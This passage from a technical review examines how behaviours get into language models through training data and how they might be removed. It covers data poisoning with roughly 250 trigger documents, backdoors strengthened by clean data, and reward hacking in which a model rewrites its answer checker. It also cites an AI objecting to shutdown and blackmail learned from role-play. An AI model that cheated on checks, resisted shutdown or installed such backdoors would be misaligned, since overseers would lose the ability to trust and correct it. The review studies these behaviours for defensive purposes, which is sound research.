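As an illustration with invented numbers, imagine a model that learns only by counting. For each context, it counts the training documents that show a behavior and those that don't, and then shows the behavior at this rate:

rate = (documents showing the behavior + 1) / (all documents in the context + 2)

The extra 1 and 2, known as add-one smoothing, keep the rate from reaching exactly 0% or 100% after only a few documents.

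Suppose a trigger occurs in 250 documents, and all of them show the behavior. The rate of the behavior after the trigger is 251/252, or 99.6%. The formula does not include the rest of the training data, so the attacker needs no more documents for a large collection than for a small one.

Now suppose that an ordinary context, such as a request for advice, occurs in 1,000,000 documents, and that 60% of them flatter the user. A developer wants to reduce the rate to 10%. Smoothing makes no practical difference with so many documents. For n documents, a current rate p and a target rate r, the developer needs

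deletions = n × (p − r) / (1 − r)

additions = n × (p − r) / r

The first formula gives 555,556 flattering documents to delete, and the second gives 5,000,000 documents without flattery to add. Both numbers are proportional to n, so a collection a hundred times larger requires a hundred times as many deletions or additions.

The developer can get a much lower rate by changing the context. If 250 clean documents all share a distinctive new feature, such as an unusual phrase in the prompt, the rate falls to 1/252, or 0.4%, where that feature is present, but stays at 60% everywhere else. This kind of removal is an installation, because it adds good behavior in a narrower context and leaves the old disposition unchanged. Something similar probably happened when Dubiński and colleagues mixed harmless chats with insecure code, because their model behaved well in ordinary chat but not when asked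 to format its answers as Python strings.

Narrower contexts also help explain why rewriting documents can work when deleting them doesn't. If a model has no documents for a context, it presumably falls back on its behavior in broader ones. That fits the Gemini study, where dropping the 540 role-play prompts did not stop the blackmail, but writing new answers to them did. In the counting model, 540 answers without the behavior would lower its rate in role-play to 1/542.

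The model is wrong in several ways. It predicts that a single document would give a rate of 2/3, but 100 documents were too few for the gibberish backdoor. Counting therefore explains why the number of documents needed for installation need not grow with the training data, but not why that number is around 250. The model also keeps contexts separate, which real language models don't. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) found in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* that learning a new fact can make a language model apply it inappropriately in unrelated contexts, which they call priming.

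Counting also ignores the order of the documents, which matters a lot in further training. Suppose instead that each new document moves the rate 1% of the way toward what that document shows. After m documents without flattery, the rate is 0.6 × 0.99^m, which falls below 10% after 179 documents, however large the original collection was. This is closer to what OpenAI found when about 140 good examples reversed emergent misalignment. But the correction is just as easy to undo, since 81 flattering documents would bring the rate back to 60%. If Ji and colleagues are right about elasticity, that is another reason to expect the old behavior to return.

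### The effect of deleting one document

In a neural network, documents share weights, so the effect of deleting one depends on all the others. Influence functions estimate this effect without retraining. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, start from a model whose weights minimize the total loss on its training data. At that point the pulls of the individual documents cancel out. Deleting document i removes its pull, the gradient gᵢ, and the weights settle nearby:

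change in weights ≈ H⁻¹gᵢ

H, the Hessian, describes how steeply the total loss rises when the weights move in each direction. If f is a measure of some behavior and ∇f is its gradient, then

change in behavior ≈ ∇f · H⁻¹gᵢ

H is a sum over all the training documents. In a direction that affects the predictions on most of them, H grows with the size of the collection, so each deletion has a smaller effect. But if a simple model has a separate weight for the trigger, only the documents that contain the trigger add to H in the direction of that weight. The influence of each poisoned document then depends on how many others contain the trigger, much as in the counting model.

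Adding up individual influences is the easiest way to estimate the effect of deleting a group of documents, but the estimate can be badly wrong. In the flattery example, deleting one flattering document lowers the rate by about 0.00004 percentage points. At that pace, lowering the rate by 50 percentage points would take 1,250,000 deletions, more than the 600,000 flattering documents that exist. It actually takes 555,556, because each deletion gives the remaining documents more weight.

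Koh and colleagues correct for this by using the Hessian of the remaining documents. In the example, that means dividing by the 444,444 documents left instead of the original million:

555,556 × 0.4 / 444,444 = 0.5

This is the reduction the developer wanted. The correction takes a lot of computation for a large model because it requires a new Hessian for every group.

Koh and colleagues also compared estimated and actual effects for simple classifiers, on tasks such as detecting spam and predicting hospital readmissions. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups of similar or influential examples, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data. Adding up the influences of a group's examples usually underestimated the group's effect, but it ranked the groups almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. This pattern does not always hold, since they also constructed cases where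 it breaks down.

Redundant documents are the hardest case. Koh and colleagues point out that removing one member of a cluster may hardly change a model even though removing the whole cluster would. A backdoor installed with 500 documents should work equally well after losing any one of them, so each document's individual influence is near zero, but deleting most of them would disable the backdoor. A developer who looked only at individual influences might conclude that none of the 500 mattered.

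### Flipping one prediction

Yang and colleagues used the same additive estimate to search for small deletion sets. Their basic method ranks the training examples by their estimated influence on a prediction and removes them in order until the prediction is expected to flip. An improved version then updates the model as if those examples were gone and looks for a smaller set among them. For film reviews represented by word counts, this reduced the average set from 247 examples to 151. Across five tasks and two ways of representing text, the averages ranged from 134 to 569. Some predictions depended on small sets even when the classifier was confident in the prediction.

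Yang and colleagues tested only regularized logistic regression, a simple model for which influence estimates work well. Even for this model, retraining didn't always confirm the result. In one test on tweets, the method proposed a set for 90% of the predictions, but only 68% flipped.

For neural networks, *Datamodels* replaced the influence formula with an experiment. It trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. For each test image, it then fitted a formula that adds up one weight for every training image present. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the real effect of removing 10 to 1,280 images. One likely reason for this accuracy is that the weights came from classifiers already missing half their data, so they reflect what an image contributes when many others are absent.

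The deletion counts depended heavily on the method. For a fifth of the test images, *Datamodels* found fewer than 40 training images whose removal caused a mistake, while the best of the older methods needed more than 600. A small set may therefore exist even when a search fails to find one, including for the traits that Rosser and Lee could not filter out of OLMo.

Still, a disposition is harder to delete than a single prediction. A flattering model flatters people about their poems, business plans and code, and its answer about each may depend on a different set of documents. Even if every set is small, the developer has to delete enough sets to change most of the answers.

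### Why the number is often a fraction

*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) studies a similar problem in economics, namely whether dropping a small part of a study's data could reverse its conclusion. In a typical analysis of N data points, each point has an influence of roughly 1/N. Dropping a fraction α removes αN points, so N cancels out. The total effect therefore depends on the fraction dropped, and collecting more data doesn't make the conclusion more robust to dropping the same fraction.

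In their approximation, dropping a fraction α can overturn a result if

signal / noise ≤ shape

The signal is how far the estimate has to move to change the conclusion. The noise is the typical size of a data point's influence multiplied by N, and unlike the usual standard error, it doesn't shrink as the sample grows. The shape depends on α, the fraction of the data dropped, and on how extreme the most influential points are, but it can't exceed √(α(1 − α)). For α = 1%, this limit is about 0.1, so as long as the approximation holds, dropping 1% of the data can't overturn a result whose signal is more than a tenth of the noise.

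Some published results are well below that limit. Broderick and colleagues could reverse the sign of certain health effects in a large study of public health insurance in Oregon by dropping less than 1% of the sample. In a study of small loans in Mexico, dropping a single household out of about 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on business profit. That estimate was not statistically different from zero to begin with, but dropping 15 households produced a statistically significant gain. Other results held up after the loss of 5% or even 10% of the data.

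The same reasoning applies to a language model's habits when the required change is small. In the counting model, lowering a rate from 51% to 50% means deleting 2% of the documents, which is 20,000 out of a million or 2 million out of a hundred million. Lowering a rate from 60% to 10% means deleting more than half of the documents. Broderick and colleagues designed their approximation for deleting small fractions of the data, and for a change this large it would wrongly imply that no number of deletions is enough.

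### How concentrated influence is in language models

Deleting a few documents could still remove a behavior if those documents accounted for most of the influence on it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) examined this in pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters, using EK-FAC, the approximation that Rosser and Lee later tried on OLMo. Influence roughly followed a power law, so the most influential passages mattered far more than typical ones, but the total was spread over many passages. Grosse and colleagues concluded that typical behaviors don't come from memorizing a handful of passages.

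This would explain why careful selection of documents can greatly weaken a behavior at first without removing it. When Rosser and colleagues replaced the best-chosen 1% of documents in the Phantom Transfer data, they halved the implanted preference. They note that language model judges can work well when a behavior is obvious from the documents, but much less well when the signal is subtle and spread across the data.

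Influential documents may also be hard to recognize. Grosse and colleagues looked for the training passages that most influenced an answer in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages mostly shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a science fiction story about a computer called Hal, and the next described a man struggling to survive in a desert. A developer trying to remove objections to being shut down would probably not think to delete the desert story.

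These findings are estimates, and Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the pretraining data. They also warn that influence functions for neural networks match the results of retraining poorly. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested such methods on several tasks and found poor performance in most settings. They attribute this to errors in approximating the Hessian, training that may not have reached a minimum, and changes in weights that need not produce matching changes in behavior.

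### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean documents without the trigger can make a backdoor work, an effect they call homeopathic learning. Under the counting model, these documents would have no effect. In their experiment with number lists, a student trained on 5,000 lists that the German teacher had written for Michael never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users, the student answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and never answered other users in German.

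Training on the 5,000 lists for just as long produced no German, so the extra training steps were not the cause. Without clean data, twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German in at most 4.0% of answers. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned lists. Replacing its number lists with general instructions eliminated the German, as did removing the names from all the examples.

The effect extends to harmful behavior. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on 970 examples in which the assistant games the grading of a task, under a system prompt that asks it to do so. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When they replaced 80% of the examples with ordinary answers under a normal system prompt, the rate under the original prompt rose to 15.7%, even though only about 194 of the bad examples remained.

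Clarke and colleagues put their explanation, that the model can link the German to either the task or the name, into numbers with ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. One weight, u, belongs to the task of continuing lists, and another, v, belongs to the name. Matching clean examples push u toward zero. The fitted weights minimize

nₚ(1 − u − v)² + (a + q × n_c)u² + cv²

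Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c are the penalties on the two weights. The penalty on the task weight is much smaller because a task takes up far more of the input than a name, so a small weight on it has a large effect. An ordinary conversation with Michael contains the name but not the task, so the trait appears there with strength

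v = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n_c))

With the constants that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives:

| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | Match between tasks (q) | Strength of the trait (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 0.03 |
| 30,000 | 0 | – | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 (unrelated) | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 (same task) | 0.76 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 1 (same task) | 0.25 |

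Without matching clean data, the model associates nearly all of the trait with the task, and adding poisoned examples doesn't change this. With plenty of matching clean data, the last term in the formula is close to zero and v approaches 1/(1 + c/nₚ), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This may reconcile homeopathic learning with the 250-document result. The pretraining data already contained so much text without the trigger that more would have made little difference.

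The regression also corrects the counting model's assumption that the language model already knows which feature defines the context. In practice, the language model has to learn this from contrasts in the data. If the corrections all share a feature that the bad examples lack, the language model may learn to behave well only when that feature is present.

Some results don't fit the regression. Gemma-3-4b-it learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data, which the formula rules out. The training algorithm also mattered, since the student never answered in German when trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. Adding clean data began to weaken the backdoor once batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example. In the 250-document study, most batches must have contained none, yet training still installed the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues tested only small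 models and mostly trained a limited set of added weights, so it is unclear how common the effect is in full-scale training.

### What remains of a passage seen once

In the counting model, a document's effect also never fades. *Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) tested how long a single passage affects a real model by training 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. The models were trained in eight groups of four, with a different random seed for each group. The four models in a group were identical until step 200 of 9,536, when three of them each had one of the 256 rows of text in the batch replaced. The first model's new row contained a short passage about a person mentioned four times in the training data, the second's contained a passage about an invented person, and the third's contained random characters. The fourth model kept the original row.

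Fifty steps later, the models still predicted the readable passage they had seen better than models that had seen the other readable passage. The difference was 0.039 nats per token for the invented person and 0.044 for the real one, which makes each token about 4% more probable. It appeared with all eight seeds, but Speck and Shepard could no longer detect it at the end of training.

The evidence for forgetting is stronger for the invented person, because the experiment would probably have detected that person's effect at the end if it had kept its original size. For the real person, the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect was 0.079 nats, almost twice the original effect, so the effect might have survived undetected.

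The distance between models' weights was a poor predictor of these effects. By the end, the weights of models with a replaced row were 44% as far from those of their unchanged twins as the weights of models with different seeds were from each other. But this distance was nearly the same for readable passages and random characters, and the models' predictions on new text hardly differed. This illustrates Li and colleagues' concern that weights can change without a change in behavior.

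If most documents leave such a faint trace, deleting one will usually change nothing, and anyone installing a behavior has to repeat it across documents. It is harder to explain why repetition worked so well in the 250-document study. In the largest model, the poisoned documents were about a billion tokens apart on average, which is a large part of the whole training run in Speck and Shepard's experiment. If each trace had faded before the next document arrived, larger training sets should have required more poisoned documents. Perhaps later text overwrites an ordinary passage because it uses many of the same words and patterns, whereas clean text contains nothing that would overwrite the response to a rare trigger. Larger models may also forget more slowly. Speck and Shepard tested only one model size at one early point in training, so their results can't show whether either explanation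 is right.

### Narrow and broad behaviors compared

The table compares the main results for narrow and broad behaviors. Few of these numbers are true minimums, because most experiments tried only a few dataset sizes. "Little evidence" marks cells where direct tests on language models are scarce or missing.

| Behavior | Installing | Removing by deleting documents and retraining | Removing with new or rewritten examples |
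|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, with a trigger | 250 documents for gibberish, and at least 750 examples for a hidden malicious action | Little evidence. The installation counts imply that no more than about 100 gibberish documents may remain | About 200 examples containing the trigger, while 20,000 clean samples without it had no effect |
| Narrow, a single fact or prediction | Little evidence. One early exposure to a passage left no detectable trace | Often a few hundred examples for a classifier's prediction, but removing 1,000 documents per exam question left part of a language model's knowledge | Little evidence. Mislabeling 35 images was enough for half of the predictions tested in an image classifier |
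| Broad, from a known batch of bad examples | 1,500 bad health answers among 6,000 for mild misalignment | Deleting the whole batch removed the misalignment, but deleting about half left most of it | About 140 good examples nearly eliminated misalignment on ordinary questions, but some could remain in contexts resembling the bad data |
| Broad, from ordinary training data | Little evidence on the minimum. 540 role-play answers were enough for blackmail | Deleting 25% of the fine-tuning data left much of six out of seven traits | Little evidence for finished models. 540 answers from a different teacher prevented blackmail when they were in the data from the start |

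## Training methods that make later removal easier

Developers usually train a model without planning to remove behaviors later, so a behavior they want to remove shares weights with everything else the model does. If they plan ahead, they can confine some of what the model learns to a reserved part of the network and delete that part later. This could make removal easy even when the behavior came from thousands of documents.

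### Steering what a model learns into a reserved part

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, tried this on a model with 28 million parameters that learned from simple children's stories. A fifth of the stories mentioned forests, trees or woodland, and the researchers wanted a model that was bad at these stories but good at the rest. The method has three steps:

1. Add new units to some of the network's layers.
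2. Train the model from scratch on all the stories. On selected words in stories labeled as forest stories, weaken or block the updates to the original units in those layers, so that the new units do most of the learning.
3. Delete the new units, then briefly fine-tune the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

When every forest story was labeled, filtering them all out made the model hardest to reteach, so a developer who can label them all may as well filter. When some forest stories had no label, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability on forest stories than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained the model on 64 of them. However, the more data they routed, the worse the model became at other stories.

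Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to an effect they call absorption. Once the new units have learned about forests from labeled stories, they also help predict unlabeled ones, which leaves the rest of the network less to learn. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of a model's internal activity, and that dimension also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

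Deleting the part of a model that holds confined knowledge can also damage its other abilities. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) used a similar method to confine passages that a model had memorized. The model was worse than an ordinary one even before its reserved units were deleted, and deleting them damaged it further. Cloud and colleagues saw similar damage when they routed 20 words related to virology in a model with 700 million parameters. Deletion at first hurt the model's predictions of general web text even more than those of technical biology text. A short round of fine-tuning repaired most of the general damage, but the model remained worse at biology even after retraining on two biology examples.

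### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version in Anthropic's fellowship program. It treats training documents differently depending on their labels:

| Label | Parts of the network that make the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | All | Reserved part only |
| Safe to keep | All except the reserved part | All except the reserved part |
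| None | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The documents labeled as safe prepare the model for this by training it to work without those weights.

In one test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove its Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, the model saw 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is about 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. This share fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. With filtering, the missed text would have had its full effect.

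If the same rate applied to the gibberish backdoor, an attacker would need about 37,000 unlabeled documents to match the effect of 250. Nobody has tested this, and the method would need enough labeled examples of the same attack for the reserved part to learn the backdoor first.

A larger test removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. An automatic classifier labeled the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens, and the researchers marked a random 10% of the other text as safe to keep. They compared the result with two filters, one that deleted only biology articles and one that also deleted medicine, chemistry and environmental science. To measure the cost, they calculated how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same performance. They also measured how much biology text it took to bring each model's biology back to the level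 of an ordinary model:

| Method | Cost in general knowledge | Cost in subjects close to biology | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology filter | −10% | 7% | 85 million |
| Broad filter | −15% | 67% | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 5% | 38% | 92 million |
| RMU, an unlearning algorithm | – | – | 13 million |

The negative values are gains. The filtered models made them because they spent the same total computation on the remaining subjects. Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter and preserved more of the neighboring subjects than the broad filter. The masked model resisted relearning about as well as the filtered ones, although part of its resistance may come from being weaker overall. These models are too small for tests of dangerous abilities, so the researchers could measure only how well the models predicted text.

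Both methods require developers to choose the unwanted subject before pretraining. They can do this for biological weapons, which they already worry about, but not for a disposition that nobody notices until the model is finished.

### A test on cheating

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the idea to a disposition, reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Their method, GRAFT, freezes a pretrained model's weights and adds two new sets. When a monitor flags an answer as cheating, the training algorithm updates only the second set. All other answers, including any cheating the monitor missed, update both sets. The developer deletes the second set after training.

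In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to solve arithmetic puzzles through reinforcement learning. It also had to return the program that checked its answer, so it could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes, removing a rule from the check, or switching to an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the first trick. When the researchers penalized flagged answers, the model stopped using that trick but removed a rule in about 26% of its answers. With GRAFT, the model used the first trick in up to 38% of its answers while both sets of weights were active. After the researchers deleted the second set, the model cheated in 1.6% of its answers, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning, and was better at solving puzzles honestly than it had been before training.

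A second experiment is closer to the filtering studies. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of AI agents doing programming tasks. The agents cheated in half of the records, and the researchers labeled a random fifth of these, or 10% of all the data. They then gave the model 99 new tasks with a prompt that told it to cheat:

| Training | Approximate share of tasks with cheating |
|---|---|
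| None | 30% |
| All cheating records filtered out | 30% |
| Both sets of weights, without routing | 80% |
| GRAFT | 0% |

With only one in five cheating records identified, GRAFT removed more of the tendency to cheat than a perfect filter did. The filter could only prevent the model from learning to cheat from the new data, while GRAFT also seems to have suppressed a tendency the model already had. That may not always be desirable, since the model was ignoring an instruction. Each result comes from a single training run, and without the prompt most methods produced too little cheating for a clear comparison.

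This is the most promising result for removing a disposition with incomplete labels, but the reason it works is uncertain. In the puzzle experiment, the model already earned high rewards from the first trick, so training put little pressure on it to find others. That can't explain the programming result, because the training records in that experiment were fixed. Absorption might explain it, but the evidence is mixed. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabeled Spanish text mainly updated the reserved weights, while Ward and colleagues saw no such clear separation in small exploratory tests.

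GRAFT fails if what the second set learns from the kinds of cheating the monitor flags doesn't carry over to the kinds it misses. The deletion can also remove useful skills, so the method often does worse on the intended task than simple penalties do. To limit this, the researchers also trained the model with the second set switched off, usually on tasks where it could not cheat. Skipping this step made little difference in the puzzle experiment, but in two of six smaller tests the model lost nearly all its ability at the task.

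GRAFT requires less foresight from the developer than pretraining methods do, because it works on an already pretrained model. But someone still has to suspect the behavior before post-training and be able to recognize some examples of it.

### Keeping data sources separate

A developer can divide a model by data source, which avoids having to predict which behavior will be unwanted. Shi and colleagues (2025) did this in *FlexOlmo*, a language model made up of modules called experts. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes the approach as training a separate expert on each data source and then merging the experts. The developer can later withdraw a source by deleting its expert. The disadvantages are that the experts can't learn jointly from all the data and that a model with millions of sources would need millions of experts.

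*What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* shows how to make this kind of removal exact in image generators. The model consists of a fixed base model and a small set of added weights for each source:

combined weights = θ₀ + Σ w_g Δ_g

Here θ₀ is the base model, Δ_g is what the model learned from source g, and w_g is how much source g contributes to the current image. To remove a source, the developer drops its term and recalculates the contributions of the others. The result is identical to a model rebuilt without the source if three conditions hold:

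- The shared settings, including the base model, stay the same whichever sources are present.
- Each Δ_g depends only on its own source's data.
- A fixed rule sets the contributions, using only the prompt, the state of the image so far and the sources still present.

The last condition rules out a selector trained on all the sources, because the selector would still reflect the removed one. In tests with nine sources, all invented artists and characters, the recombined models produced images bit-for-bit identical to those from models assembled without the removed source. This held for all 72 removals with each of seven rules.

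Exact removal of a source does not guarantee that a behavior disappears. When the researchers added a near-duplicate of one character's data as a separate source, removing either copy alone left the character in the images, and removing both eliminated it. The guarantee also doesn't cover what the base model learned in its own training. For a language model, that could include most of the traits that survived filtering in the OLMo study.

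Ghosal and colleagues let sources share a pool of units, so the model doesn't need a separate module for each source. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia and treated each of its roughly 6 million articles as a source. Each layer had 500 units that were always active and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article's title determined which 100 units from the pool were active while the model trained on it. So many combinations of 100 units are possible that each article can have its own without making the model larger.

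The pool units tend to learn facts found in only one article, because text from other articles interferes with them less often. The units that are always active learn what many articles share. To remove an article, the developer stops using its combination of pool units. In tests, this removed facts found only in that article and kept facts that other articles also contained, much as retraining without the article did. The model matched an ordinary one on four tests of general ability. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed the Harry Potter books from a model. During later fine-tuning, it relearned them no faster than a model that had never seen them, while a standard unlearning method failed within ten steps of the same fine-tuning.

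A developer using this design has to decide before training what counts as a source, but doesn't have to predict which source will become a problem. This works well for copyright claims but much less well for dispositions such as flattery, which would appear in many sources. The always-active units would probably learn flattery, and removing any one source would leave it in place. The researchers tested only pretraining and list post-training as an open problem.

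### Training a new model on an unlearned one

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) proposes a method for models that have already been trained. The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning algorithm, then trains a new student model to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. Unlearning often hides knowledge that remains in the weights, but the student is trained only on the outputs. If the outputs never contain the knowledge, a student that starts from random weights has little opportunity to learn it.

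The developer can wait until the unwanted behavior appears and does not need to prepare the original model in advance. However, the method requires another large training run, and the student may lose useful abilities that the teacher's outputs don't cover well. Those outputs must also be free of the unwanted behavior. It is easier to keep a technical subject out of them than a disposition, because harmless-looking answers can pass on a disposition, as in Phantom Transfer.

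### Predicting what a deletion would do

Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, describes a way to predict, without retraining, how a model would behave if its training data had lacked a chosen set of documents. Let wᵢ be 0 if training uses document i normally and 1 if it ignores the document, and let f(w) measure some behavior of the resulting model. Around the original training run, where every wᵢ is 0,

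f(w) = f(0) + Σ aᵢwᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ + …

The first sum treats each document's effect separately, like the additive estimates from influence functions. The later terms describe how the effects depend on each other, which matters when documents are redundant. For a trillion training examples, the second sum alone would have about 10²⁴ terms, far too many to store. Gunn's method therefore calculates how the trained model responds when the weights on all the documents change slightly in a random pattern. It repeats this for many patterns and combines the results to estimate the effect of deleting a particular set of documents.

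Gunn proves that the error can be made as small as desired if the later terms shrink fast enough, an assumption called stability. But the computation grows with the inverse square of the error, so cutting the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as much computation. The guarantee also weakens as the number of deleted documents rises.

Gunn has tested the method only on microgpt, a tiny model that learns to generate names. Gunn used it to predict how well the model would handle the name "max" if the 18 training names containing an "x" had been absent. Including the later terms made the predictions more accurate than using the first sum alone. The calculation used 500 random patterns, each of which takes at least as much computation as an ordinary training run, so the method is impractical for a large language model.

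The main attraction of Gunn's method is that the developer can choose both the behavior and the documents after training, although the preparatory calculations have to be done first. The method does not find the documents itself, but a search like the one in *Datamodels* could propose sets, and the method could check each one without retraining. If a small set of documents was responsible for a trait, this combination might find it, and the developer would then have to retrain only once to remove the trait. For a trait that depends on a quarter of the data or more, the method's prediction would be least reliable and the retraining might still fail.
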